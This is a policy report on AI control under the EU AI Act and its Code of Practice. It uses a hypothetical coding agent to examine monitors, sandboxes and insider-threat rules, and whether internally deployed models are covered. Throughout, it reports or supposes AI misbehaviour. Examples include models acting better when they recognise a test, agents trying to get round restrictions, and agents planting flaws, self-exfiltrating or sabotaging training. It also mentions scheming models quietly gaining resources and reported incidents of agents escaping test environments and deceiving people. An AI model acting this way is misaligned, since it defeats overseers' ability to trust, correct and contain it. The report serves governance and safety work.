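# AI control for general-purpose AI models: what it does, how it is regulated and what it can guarantee

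## What AI control is and which EU rules apply to it

AI control is a set of measures that limit the harm an AI model can do even if the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A typical measure is a monitor, a person or automated system that reviews what the model does and raises alerts. Another is a limit on the files and networks the model can reach. Control differs from alignment, which is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable models (the companies that develop them and place them on the market) to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice for these models lists loss of control as one of those risks and defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

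### A coding agent with uncertain aims

Suppose a company develops a large model and uses it as a coding agent on the company's own software. The agent reads the code, writes changes, runs tests and submits the result. Some of that software trains the next model, and some of it runs the company's security. The company cannot fully verify the agent's aims. Staff can test the agent, but models sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

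Alignment work tries to give the agent the right aims, so the company first has to write down what it wants. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal 2026 literature review by miclchen, describes two such documents. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's policies above a developer's instructions, and those above a user's requests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models devotes more of its text to reasons, on the theory that a model that has learned the reasons will cope better with situations the rules don't cover. Both companies use these documents in training and can then test whether the model's behaviour matches. If alignment succeeded, the coding agent would have no inclination to slip a flaw into the code, whether or not anyone was looking. Success is hard to establish, though. Anthropic reported only moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 had no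 consistent dangerous goals, and added that the evidence was not fully conclusive.

AI control is designed for the possibility that alignment may have failed. The company gives the agent access only to the parts of the codebase its task needs, records every session, has a monitor read the records, and holds back changes to security-critical code until a person has reviewed them. These measures don't change the agent's aims, but they make a bad aim harder to act on and easier to notice.

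OpenAI runs something close to this. By miclchen's account, the system that the company described in March 2026 covered about 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. Over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately attacking the system to test it. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for coherent scheming. These figures are only partly reassuring, because OpenAI also wrote that it could not confidently estimate how much the monitor missed. The monitoring, a control measure, also found a recurring fault, overeagerness, in which agents tried to get round restrictions that kept them from completing a user's task. In one case the developer's own instructions had encouraged this, and rewriting them, which is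 alignment work, made the behaviour rarer but did not end it.

Human oversight, which overlaps with control, means that people watch what a model does and can step in to correct or stop it, as when an engineer reads the agent's change and rejects it. Control usually includes some human oversight, but it also includes automated monitors and technical limits, because no staff could read tens of millions of agent runs. Control must also meet a stricter standard. It has to keep working even if the agent is trying to get past it, so an engineer who approves every change after a glance provides some oversight but very little control.

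Protection from misuse deals with a different adversary, the person giving the instructions. If an intruder takes over an engineer's account and tells the agent to plant a flaw, a model that has learned to refuse such requests is a real defence. That defence is much weaker against a misaligned model, because it depends on the model's cooperation. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a monitor that catches planted flaws whether an intruder requested them or the model planted them unprompted.

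Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, pioneered control as a research programme, and leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have increasingly taken it up. Interest grew first because companies were deploying agents without waiting for proof of the agents' aims, and then because of incidents involving agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed to incidents that summer in which agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

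### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and much of it classifies AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs, down to uses with little or no risk. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, but the coding agent still comes under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, whose duties apply to the model whatever people use it for. These duties bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. We therefore assume that the company in the example also sells its model to European customers, since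 a model used only inside the company raises a separate question.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. These transparency and copyright rules would do little about a misaligned coding agent.

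The safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model to this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

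Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. CSET counts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class, though much stronger ones have since replaced all four. The Commission has to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. A provider can contest the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Those guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according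 to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Training computation is a proxy for capability and does not indicate a model's aims, so providers of models above the threshold have the same duties whether their models are well or badly aligned. This is a sensible starting point for control, which matters most when a model is capable and its aims are uncertain.

The duties themselves are short. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must do four things beyond the general duties:

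- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

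That list does not mention monitors, permissions or misaligned models. The second duty matters most for the coding agent. If a misaligned agent could cause harm on a systemic scale, its provider must reduce that risk, but the article does not specify how. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but providers of models already on the market at the earlier date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these duties or the enforcement date (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

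### What the Code of Practice adds

Codes of practice are meant to supply the missing detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps providers and others to draw up codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers should assess and manage systemic risks. Independent experts prepared the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter matters for AI control, and it is relevant only to the few providers with systemic-risk models.

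Providers do not have to sign the Code of Practice, but those that don't still have every duty in the Act and must show by "alternative adequate means" that they meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a signatory that carried out every measure could still, in principle, be in breach of Article 55. In the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament state that codes of practice have limited legal effect and carry no "presumption of conformity". CSET had written in July 2025 that signatories would enjoy this presumption, meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof of compliance, which turned out to be wrong, or at least too strong. Under the Act, a provider gets the presumption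 by complying with a harmonised European standard, so far as the standard covers the duty in question. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and it has confirmed that this Code is.

Signing the Code gives a provider an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they adhere to the Code. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and can expect more requests for information and model access. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories then decide whether to sign the new version.

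The gap analysis makes the Code a yardstick for companies that declined to sign. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also describes the Code as informing how the Commission assesses other approaches. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the same effect in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the AI Office's letters of August 2026 show that it expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters some other way.

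The signatory list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the safety chapter. In practice, the safety chapter binds fewer companies than are on the list, because many signatories are smaller firms and a provider without a systemic-risk model can limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties. Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

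A signatory of the safety chapter takes on ten commitments.

| | Commitment | What the signatory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Writes, follows and updates a standing document on how it manages systemic risk |
| 2 | Risk identification | Identifies the model's systemic risks and develops scenarios for each |
| 3 | Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates each risk and keeps watch after release |
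| 4 | Risk acceptance | Sets criteria for acceptable risk and proceeds only if the model meets them |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Puts appropriate safeguards in place throughout the model's life |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access |
| 7 | Model Reports | Justifies the release of each model to the AI Office in writing |
| 8 | Responsibility | Names who manages the risks, funds them and promotes a healthy risk culture |
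| 9 | Serious incidents | Tracks incidents and reports them to the AI Office |
| 10 | Documentation | Keeps records and publishes summaries where necessary |

None of the ten commitments has "control" in its title, but several bear on the coding agent. The chapter covers models and leaves out the AI systems that companies build from them. An agent is such a system, because it combines a model with software and tools. But Samwald and colleagues add that a provider assessing a model should consider the software and tools it can foresee being used with the model. The sources of risk that a signatory considers under commitment 2 include misalignment with human intent, the capability to evade human oversight, and the level of human oversight. A provider therefore cannot leave the agent's uncertain aims out of its risk assessment.

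The Code's safeguard requirements are more specific for some threats than for others. Commitment 6 requires a signatory to say which attackers its security should withstand, and the list must include insider threats. The glossary defines these to cover AI models as well as people, and gives a model's removal of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as one example. The coding agent would clearly meet this definition if it tried to copy itself out of the company. If it stayed inside and secretly wrote bad code, the�relevant rule would mainly be commitment 5, which requires "appropriate" safeguards but largely leaves the choice to the provider. Commitment 5 does mention defence against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations", as the last item in a list of examples, among measures that the drafters call emerging.

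## How the Code of Practice came to cover AI control

The clause about a model subverting its other safeguards appears in the final Code but in none of the three drafts before it. AI models first appear as a possible insider threat in March 2025. The drafters published every version, two of them with notes explaining the changes, so each addition is easy to date, but it is much harder to find out who asked for it.

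### Four versions in eight months

Thirteen experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests. Three of the groups worked on safety, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards. The experts published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) the following March. The final text came out in July 2025. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the November and December drafts drew another 354 and 336.

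| | November draft | December draft | March draft | Final text, July (Samwald and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Safety mitigations listed | Three broad kinds | Six, none about a model working against its safeguards | Seven; the new one concerns ecosystems of AI agents | Eight; the new one includes defences against a model subverting its other mitigations |
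| Insider threats | "Screening for insider threats", without detail | Background checks and training for staff | AI models count as insiders; sandboxes are an optional example | AI models count as insiders; sandboxes are the default measure |

The name of the risk changed twice. In November the drafters described loss of control as the inability to control powerful autonomous models, and listed the use of models for AI research as a separate risk. In December they merged the two under "loss of human oversight". In March they restored "loss of control" because stakeholders had told them the original label was clearer. The July definition is the most practical of the four because it specifies what people must still be able to do with a model.

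All four versions list misalignment among the sources of risk, so the drafters had the problem in view from the start. What came late was a response to it. The November draft had only three broad kinds of safety mitigation, namely changes to a model's behaviour, safeguards placed around the model, and tools for other organisations. The December draft replaced them with six more specific ones:

- filtering the training data;
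- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs;
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests;
- restricting access, for instance to vetted users;
- giving safety tools to other organisations;
- "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour.

Most of the measures on the list address risks from users, though a provider could also use output monitoring against a misaligned model. In March the drafters added infrastructure for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as reputation systems, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. This infrastructure helps when agents interact with each other, but does little about a model that works against its own provider's safeguards.

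The drafters added the subversion clause in the last round, between March and July. It is one half of an item on "other emerging safety mitigations". The other half covers transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the same round, the drafters expanded the item on training data to mention data that could make this reasoning unfaithful. This matters for control too, because monitoring a model's reasoning is of little use if the reasoning misrepresents what the model is doing.

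The measures against insider threats were extended to AI models earlier. The December draft covered only human insiders, and its measures were background checks on employees and contractors, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. In March the drafters added "self-exfiltration or sabotage" by models, where self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. They also added sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach, to the examples. The July text keeps all this, includes AI models in the definition of insider threats, and adds the aim of reducing the risk of sabotage to the training and use of models.

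In the March draft, the drafters also wanted providers to send the AI Office an early assessment of each new model within four weeks of giving notice that the model had met or would meet the condition for systemic risk. The assessment had to cover risks that could arise during the model's development, such as a model "capable of substantially undermining safety mitigations". The drafters therefore already treated subversion as a danger for providers to report, though they did not yet list any defence against it. The final text does not include this early assessment.

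### Who asked for the changes

The drafters' notes are the best evidence of where these ideas came from, but in them the drafters credit feedback only to "stakeholders", "respondents" or "providers" in general. In a note in the March draft, they explain that they added AI models to the insider threats to account for "rogue internal deployment threat models", meaning scenarios in which a company uses a misaligned model for its own work and the model acts against the company. They don't say who suggested this change. In the same note, they credit feedback for the changes described just before and after it, which suggests that this idea was their own, but the evidence is thin because they may just have varied their wording.

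The drafters published no reason for adding the subversion clause. The final text came without notes on changes, and the earlier notes don't mention a plan to add one. The drafters may have acted on a submission, the research literature or their own judgement.

Public responses to the drafts don't settle the matter. The closest to a request for control measures is a post on the forum LessWrong, *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, published after the March draft. It urged readers to take part in an EU consultation and suggested that the Code could include "commitments to research mechanistic transparency, continuous monitoring, and post-deployment control mechanisms". These are topics more than proposed wording. "Post-deployment control mechanisms" could mean AI control as this report uses the term, or only ways to restrict a model after its release. The final text doesn't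 repeat the phrase. It does refer to transparency, but in the reasoning a model writes down, whereas mechanistic transparency usually means understanding the model's internal computation.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page industry response in the German parliament's lobby register that does not name its author, asks for a shorter and less prescriptive Code. It does not argue for or against control measures, but it asks the drafters to delete the early assessment. It argues that providers would have to submit the assessment before they had finished training and testing the model, and that the result would be a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model's reliability. The drafters did remove the assessment, but not necessarily because of this response. Many providers had complained about paperwork, and the drafters had already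 announced that they would streamline this part further.

The same author also asked the drafters to make outside testing optional and to take harmful manipulation off the main list of risks. The final text still requires outside testing, except in some cases, and harmful manipulation is still on the main list. So industry objections had some effect but did not decide the outcome. Nothing in the public record shows that companies sought or resisted the subversion clause.

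### The argument over naming control measures

The case for naming control measures in the Code is that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must treat loss of control as a risk, yet most of the listed safeguards are better suited to misuse. A compliance team could filter training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and restrict access to vetted users, and still have little protection against the model itself. If the Code named control measures, the team would know they were expected, and the AI Office could cite the Code when asking why they were missing.

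The drafters' principles lend this some support. In all three drafts, they wrote that measures should be specific enough for providers to understand how to meet them. They added that the Code might need to distinguish intentional risks from unintentional ones, and that models used in AI agents might need additional measures. The later wording listed "instances of misalignment" among the unintentional risks. A section on control would have been a natural way to apply these principles. Some respondents to the November draft had also asked for more detail on which safety mitigations the Code required.

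The most serious objection is that the science is immature. In December the chairs themselves described technical risk mitigation as a developing field with "few established solutions that are known to work". If a regulator requires a technique before anyone knows whether it works, companies may trust it too much and spend money on it that would have done more good elsewhere. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* makes a similar argument about mandatory outside testing, on the grounds that the science and standards of evaluation are "nascent", qualified assessors are few, and providers have limited resources for managing risk.

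*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts about 27 possible mitigations, found more support for outside testing. It identified eight priority measures, based on how often experts put them in their top ten and how strongly they agreed that the measures would work. One was an independent audit of a model before its release. Depending on the area of risk, 62% to 87% of experts agreed that such audits would reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought them technically feasible. For incident reporting and the sharing of security information, agreement ran from 70% to 91%. Neither measure is AI control, though both could help show whether control works. High agreement among experts doesn't resolve the complaint about too few assessors, because a measure can be feasible in principle and still lack people to carry it out.

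Because the science of outside testing was immature, the drafters kept the duty but added an exception. It covers a provider that searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. That provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters could have written a control clause the same way.

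A second worry, which the chairs raised in the December draft, is that a fixed set of mitigations might become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive". Suppose the Code had required every provider to monitor its models' written reasoning. The rule would lose much of its value if later models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, but providers would still have to comply until somebody revised the Code.

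Critics also objected to duties that go beyond the AI Act. *Key Considerations* makes this complaint about several provisions, and its objection most relevant to control concerns the line between models and systems. It argues that the Code should cover only the model and leave the surrounding software to other parts of the Act. Many control measures, such as permissions and monitors, are part of that software, so the same reasoning would count against a clause that required them. The argument is not very strong, though, because Article 55 already covers risks from a model's development and use, and a provider that runs its own agent controls both the model and the software.

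From December on, the chairs generally responded by requiring outcomes. Providers would commit to mitigations "proportionate to the risk posed by a model" and choose the techniques themselves. Some still did not consider this approach light. Miles Brundage wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with the most intensive requirements, but that this did not mean all was well.

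Requiring outcomes avoids the problem of lists of methods going out of date, but it works less well when the outcome is hard to observe. If a company wants to stop customers from extracting dangerous information, it can hire testers to attempt it and count how often they succeed. With a misaligned model, a year without incidents could mean that the safeguards held, that the model never tried anything, or that it tried and nobody noticed. The provider then has to argue that its methods are good enough, and the AI Office has to judge that argument without an agreed list of methods to compare them with.

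The chairs did not apply the principle uniformly either. For security, they listed techniques in December, turned most of them into illustrative examples in March after complaints that they were too prescriptive, and combined the two approaches in July. Appendix 4 of the final text sets objectives, names a technique for each, and lets a signatory substitute another technique that achieves the same objective. Techniques were easier to name for cybersecurity because it is an older field than AI control, but the appendix shows that a code can name a measure and still allow alternatives.

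### What binds signatories and what is only an example

Signatories must put "appropriate" safety mitigations in place throughout a model's life. Measure 5.1 also requires these mitigations to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat them. The eight listed mitigations are examples, so a signatory could use none of the defences against subversion and still follow the Code, provided its other mitigations were appropriate to the risk. Using several of the examples could still fall short if they did not fit the model's risks.

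The wording on adversarial pressure does not explicitly cover pressure from the model itself, which limits its usefulness for AI control. Its two examples, fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to remove its safeguards) and jailbreaking (wording a request to get round them), both involve a human adversary. The measure does not exclude pressure from the model, and the Code's instruction to interpret the measure in light of its purpose favours including it. However, a provider that tested only against people could cite the examples in its defence.

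Appendix 4.4 sets stricter rules for insider threats. It requires signatories to guard against them, "including" self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that signatories have to cover, so a company cannot meet this provision by vetting its staff and ignoring its models.

The appendix then sets four objectives, each with a default technique:

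| Objective | Default technique |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights from people who seek work-related access in order to do harm | Background checks on employees and contractors with access |
| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training in recognising and reporting them |
| Reduce the risk of model self-exfiltration | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage to model training and use | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |

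The objectives are binding, but a signatory may replace any of the default techniques with an alternative, which it must justify in its Model Report.

This is the firmest language on AI control in the Code, but it has gaps. If the coding agent quietly planted a flaw in the software that trains the next model, the last objective would cover this as sabotage to model training, but a check of the training data would not find it. A signatory could use only this default technique and leave the agent's most obvious opportunity open. The assurance measures in Appendix 4.5 have a similar weakness, because the technique for validating defences against insiders is "periodic personnel integrity testing", which tests people. The drafters added models to a scheme designed for staff and did not adapt every part of it.

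Commitment 6, including Appendix 4.4, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. It makes less sense for sabotage, because a misaligned agent with access to a company's code can do the same damage whether or not a stronger model is available elsewhere. For an exempt model, the signatory would have to rely on commitment 5 alone.

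Signatories can leave out control measures, but they still have to explain why their remaining safeguards are enough. In the Model Report they must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. They must also outline any new safeguards they plan for the models they expect to develop over the next six months. If they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, they must keep a record of why they chose it and show that record to the AI Office on request.

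### How control could become expected without a new clause

The Code's requirements can become stricter as the state of the art advances, even if its text stays the same. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A recital adds that an appropriate measure will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

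The drafters changed the meaning of "state of the art" between March and July. In the March draft, a method was state of the art if industry consensus treated it so, or if the AI Office confirmed in guidance that it reflected the forefront of the field. In July, according to the glossary by Samwald and colleagues, the term came to mean "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". What providers generally accept now counts only as best practice. This helps the case for control, because a measure can be state of the art before most companies have adopted it, and companies cannot prevent this by declining to agree.

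The duty itself became softer, however. Under the March text, signatories "shall implement state-of-the-art technical safety mitigations". Under the July text, they must implement appropriate ones, and the state of the art is mentioned in a recital, which guides how the commitments are read but is not itself a commitment. The July text still directly requires signatories to create and maintain a state-of-the-art Framework, which must describe the safeguards the provider would need at each level of risk. If the leading Frameworks come to include control measures, a Framework without them will be harder to defend.

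Suppose that several large providers monitor their internal coding agents, as OpenAI does, and publish evidence showing that the monitoring catches real problems. If another signatory uses a comparable agent without a monitor, the AI Office could ask it to justify that choice. The company might answer that its model is too weak to cause serious harm. If it could establish this conclusively, the recital would let it use a less advanced method. It might also show that another method is at least as safe, which a different recital encourages. If it could do neither, it would struggle to argue that its safeguards are appropriate, even though the Code never mentions monitors for coding agents.

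Evidence about common practice would matter in such a dispute. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the March draft with what leading AI companies already did or had promised to do. Such a comparison can show which measures have become best practice, but the March draft did not contain the subversion clause, so someone would need to repeat the work for the final text. A survey of companies can also only establish what is common, and the Code now defines the state of the art as going beyond common practice.

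Guidance from the AI Office would be a more direct route. Signatories accept that the Code is to be read in line with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. The drafters explained in an appendix to the March draft that guidance can bring in best practices that have emerged since publication, for which a review every two years is "ill-suited". The Office could, for example, state that it considers monitoring appropriate for agents with access to security-critical code. A provider could dispute such guidance, but signatories would know how the Office intended to interpret "appropriate".

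Standards could have a similar effect over a longer period. In November the drafters called the Code a bridge until the EU adopts harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but in later drafts they wrote only that it "may serve" as one. The final text lets signatories rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions. A harmonised standard that included control measures would have considerable influence, because complying with it would bring a presumption of conformity with the Act, which complying with the Code does not. Providers could still meet the Act by other means, and a standard that left out control would give them a respectable reason to leave it out too.

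The clearest method is to revise the Code. The debate since July 2025 has produced little concrete wording, and public proposals for a control clause in the next version are hard to find, even though the incidents Virkkunen cited would be an obvious reason to write one. A new clause based on Appendix 4.4 could set the objective of preventing a model from disabling or evading the safeguards on its own work, name monitoring as the default, and allow substitutes that a provider can justify. It could also extend the objective on sabotage from training data to code, which would close the gap that the coding agent exposes.

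Timing is a weakness of this route. If the AI Office counts from publication, the first regular review is due by July 2027. In March the drafters recommended a faster procedure for emergency updates, to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm or limit its effects, but the final safety chapter does not include one. A provider that disliked a control clause could also decline to sign the new version and defend its own approach under Article 55.

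## Deciding whether the duties cover a model used only inside a company

Every duty described so far, and any control clause in a future Code, applies only to models the AI Act covers. The coding agent came under the Act because its company also sold the underlying model to European customers. If the company used the model only internally, it would be uncertain whether the Act covered it.

### Why internal use matters for control

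A company's own agents can have wider access than any customer's, and can have it months earlier. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. During such a period, an agent may be changing the company's code, using its computing power and working close to the model weights. If control measures become compulsory only at release, they come too late for some of the harm they are meant to limit.

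*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this case at length. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first, and some never to be released, mainly for economic reasons. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so a company that automates their work can extend its lead over competitors, and may then prefer not to show them what it has.

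Their loss-of-control scenario starts with a company that unknowingly gives research work to a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues misaligned goals. The model gains access to more and more resources through its work, and nobody notices. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their models internally, so the scenario is a warning about what could happen and not a description of current practice. They recommend that companies:

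- test for scheming, and for whether control measures work, before internal use begins;
- set rules on which staff may use the strongest systems, and for what;
- create a team and a board to oversee internal use;
- share information about these systems with selected staff and government agencies;
- prepare emergency plans with governments.

The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's report on the incident attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model that existed only inside the company.

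### What counts as placing a model on the market

California's law on frontier models mentions internal use expressly. The AI Act does not, so the answer depends on how several provisions fit together.

Article 2(1)(a) has different rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The Act applies to the provider of a system once the provider places it on the market or "puts it into service". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. A company that uses its own model internally is therefore covered only if that use counts as placing the model on the market.

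Article 3 defines placing on the market as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A sale, a free download and paid access over the internet all clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a company can supply a model to itself.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* deals with this most directly. It contains four relevant rules:

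- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
- The duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
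- The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

The European Commission has explained these rules twice, with different emphasis. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), allows the exemption for internal processes only if the model does not have systemic risk, which would rule it out for frontier models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list internal use as an example of placing on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU, as screening job applicants in Dublin might. The guidelines' section on placing on the market does not repeat the exclusion of systemic-risk models. A company could infer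 that other internal use is outside the Act, although the list contains only examples and the Commission wants each case assessed on its facts.

### When a model under development already counts

Some duties begin long before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. Companies plan their computing power well ahead, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. They may therefore have to notify the Commission before training has finished. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it.

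The Commission also counts the model's lifecycle from the start of that run and includes any later development by the same provider. It expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout. A company therefore cannot treat the internal version of a model as a separate model just because it fine-tuned the version it released.

This settles what the Commission expects a provider to do before releasing a covered model. Pistillo points out that it is a separate question whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases.

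### The argument that unreleased models are covered

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, assesses the arguments on both sides in a legal memorandum. The most persuasive argument for coverage has three steps. First, a model needs software, tools and permissions to be useful inside a company, and a model combined with these is an AI system. Second, under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Third, under Recital 97, a model inside a provider's own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts that system into service. On this argument, the Act would cover the coding agent's model as soon as engineers in an EU office began to use the agent for real work.

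A shorter argument is that "placing on the market" itself includes supplying a model for use in the company's own business. The Commission's example of essential internal processes gives this reading some support. Pistillo concedes, however, that it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The Act's purpose also favours coverage. If internal systems are covered but general-purpose models inside the company are not, the Act could apply to a system built on a narrow, weak model and leave out one built on the company's most capable model. Andrš likewise argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She connects the question to AI systems that help create their successors, which often happens entirely inside a company.

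Pistillo's main argument is weakest where it relies on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override them. A court might decide that lawmakers deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule for models in Article 2(1)(a), and that a recital cannot add it. The sentence about systemic-risk models has the same weakness, and a company could also argue that it concerns only models already on the market.

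It is also unclear how courts would read "own use in the Union" if an American company let only its staff in California use the agent. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to AI systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, and that output could include research results shared with European colleagues. But that provision concerns AI systems, while the safety duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models.

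### The argument that they are not covered

The opposing argument relies mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the July incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models already on the market. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the July incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident.

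Article 2(8) excludes work done on a model before anyone puts it to use, so it is a good argument for exempting tests but a poor one for exempting everyday use. A coding agent that has spent three months writing the company's software is no longer only a research subject, even if the company calls the arrangement a trial. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unsettled whether a contained test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes.

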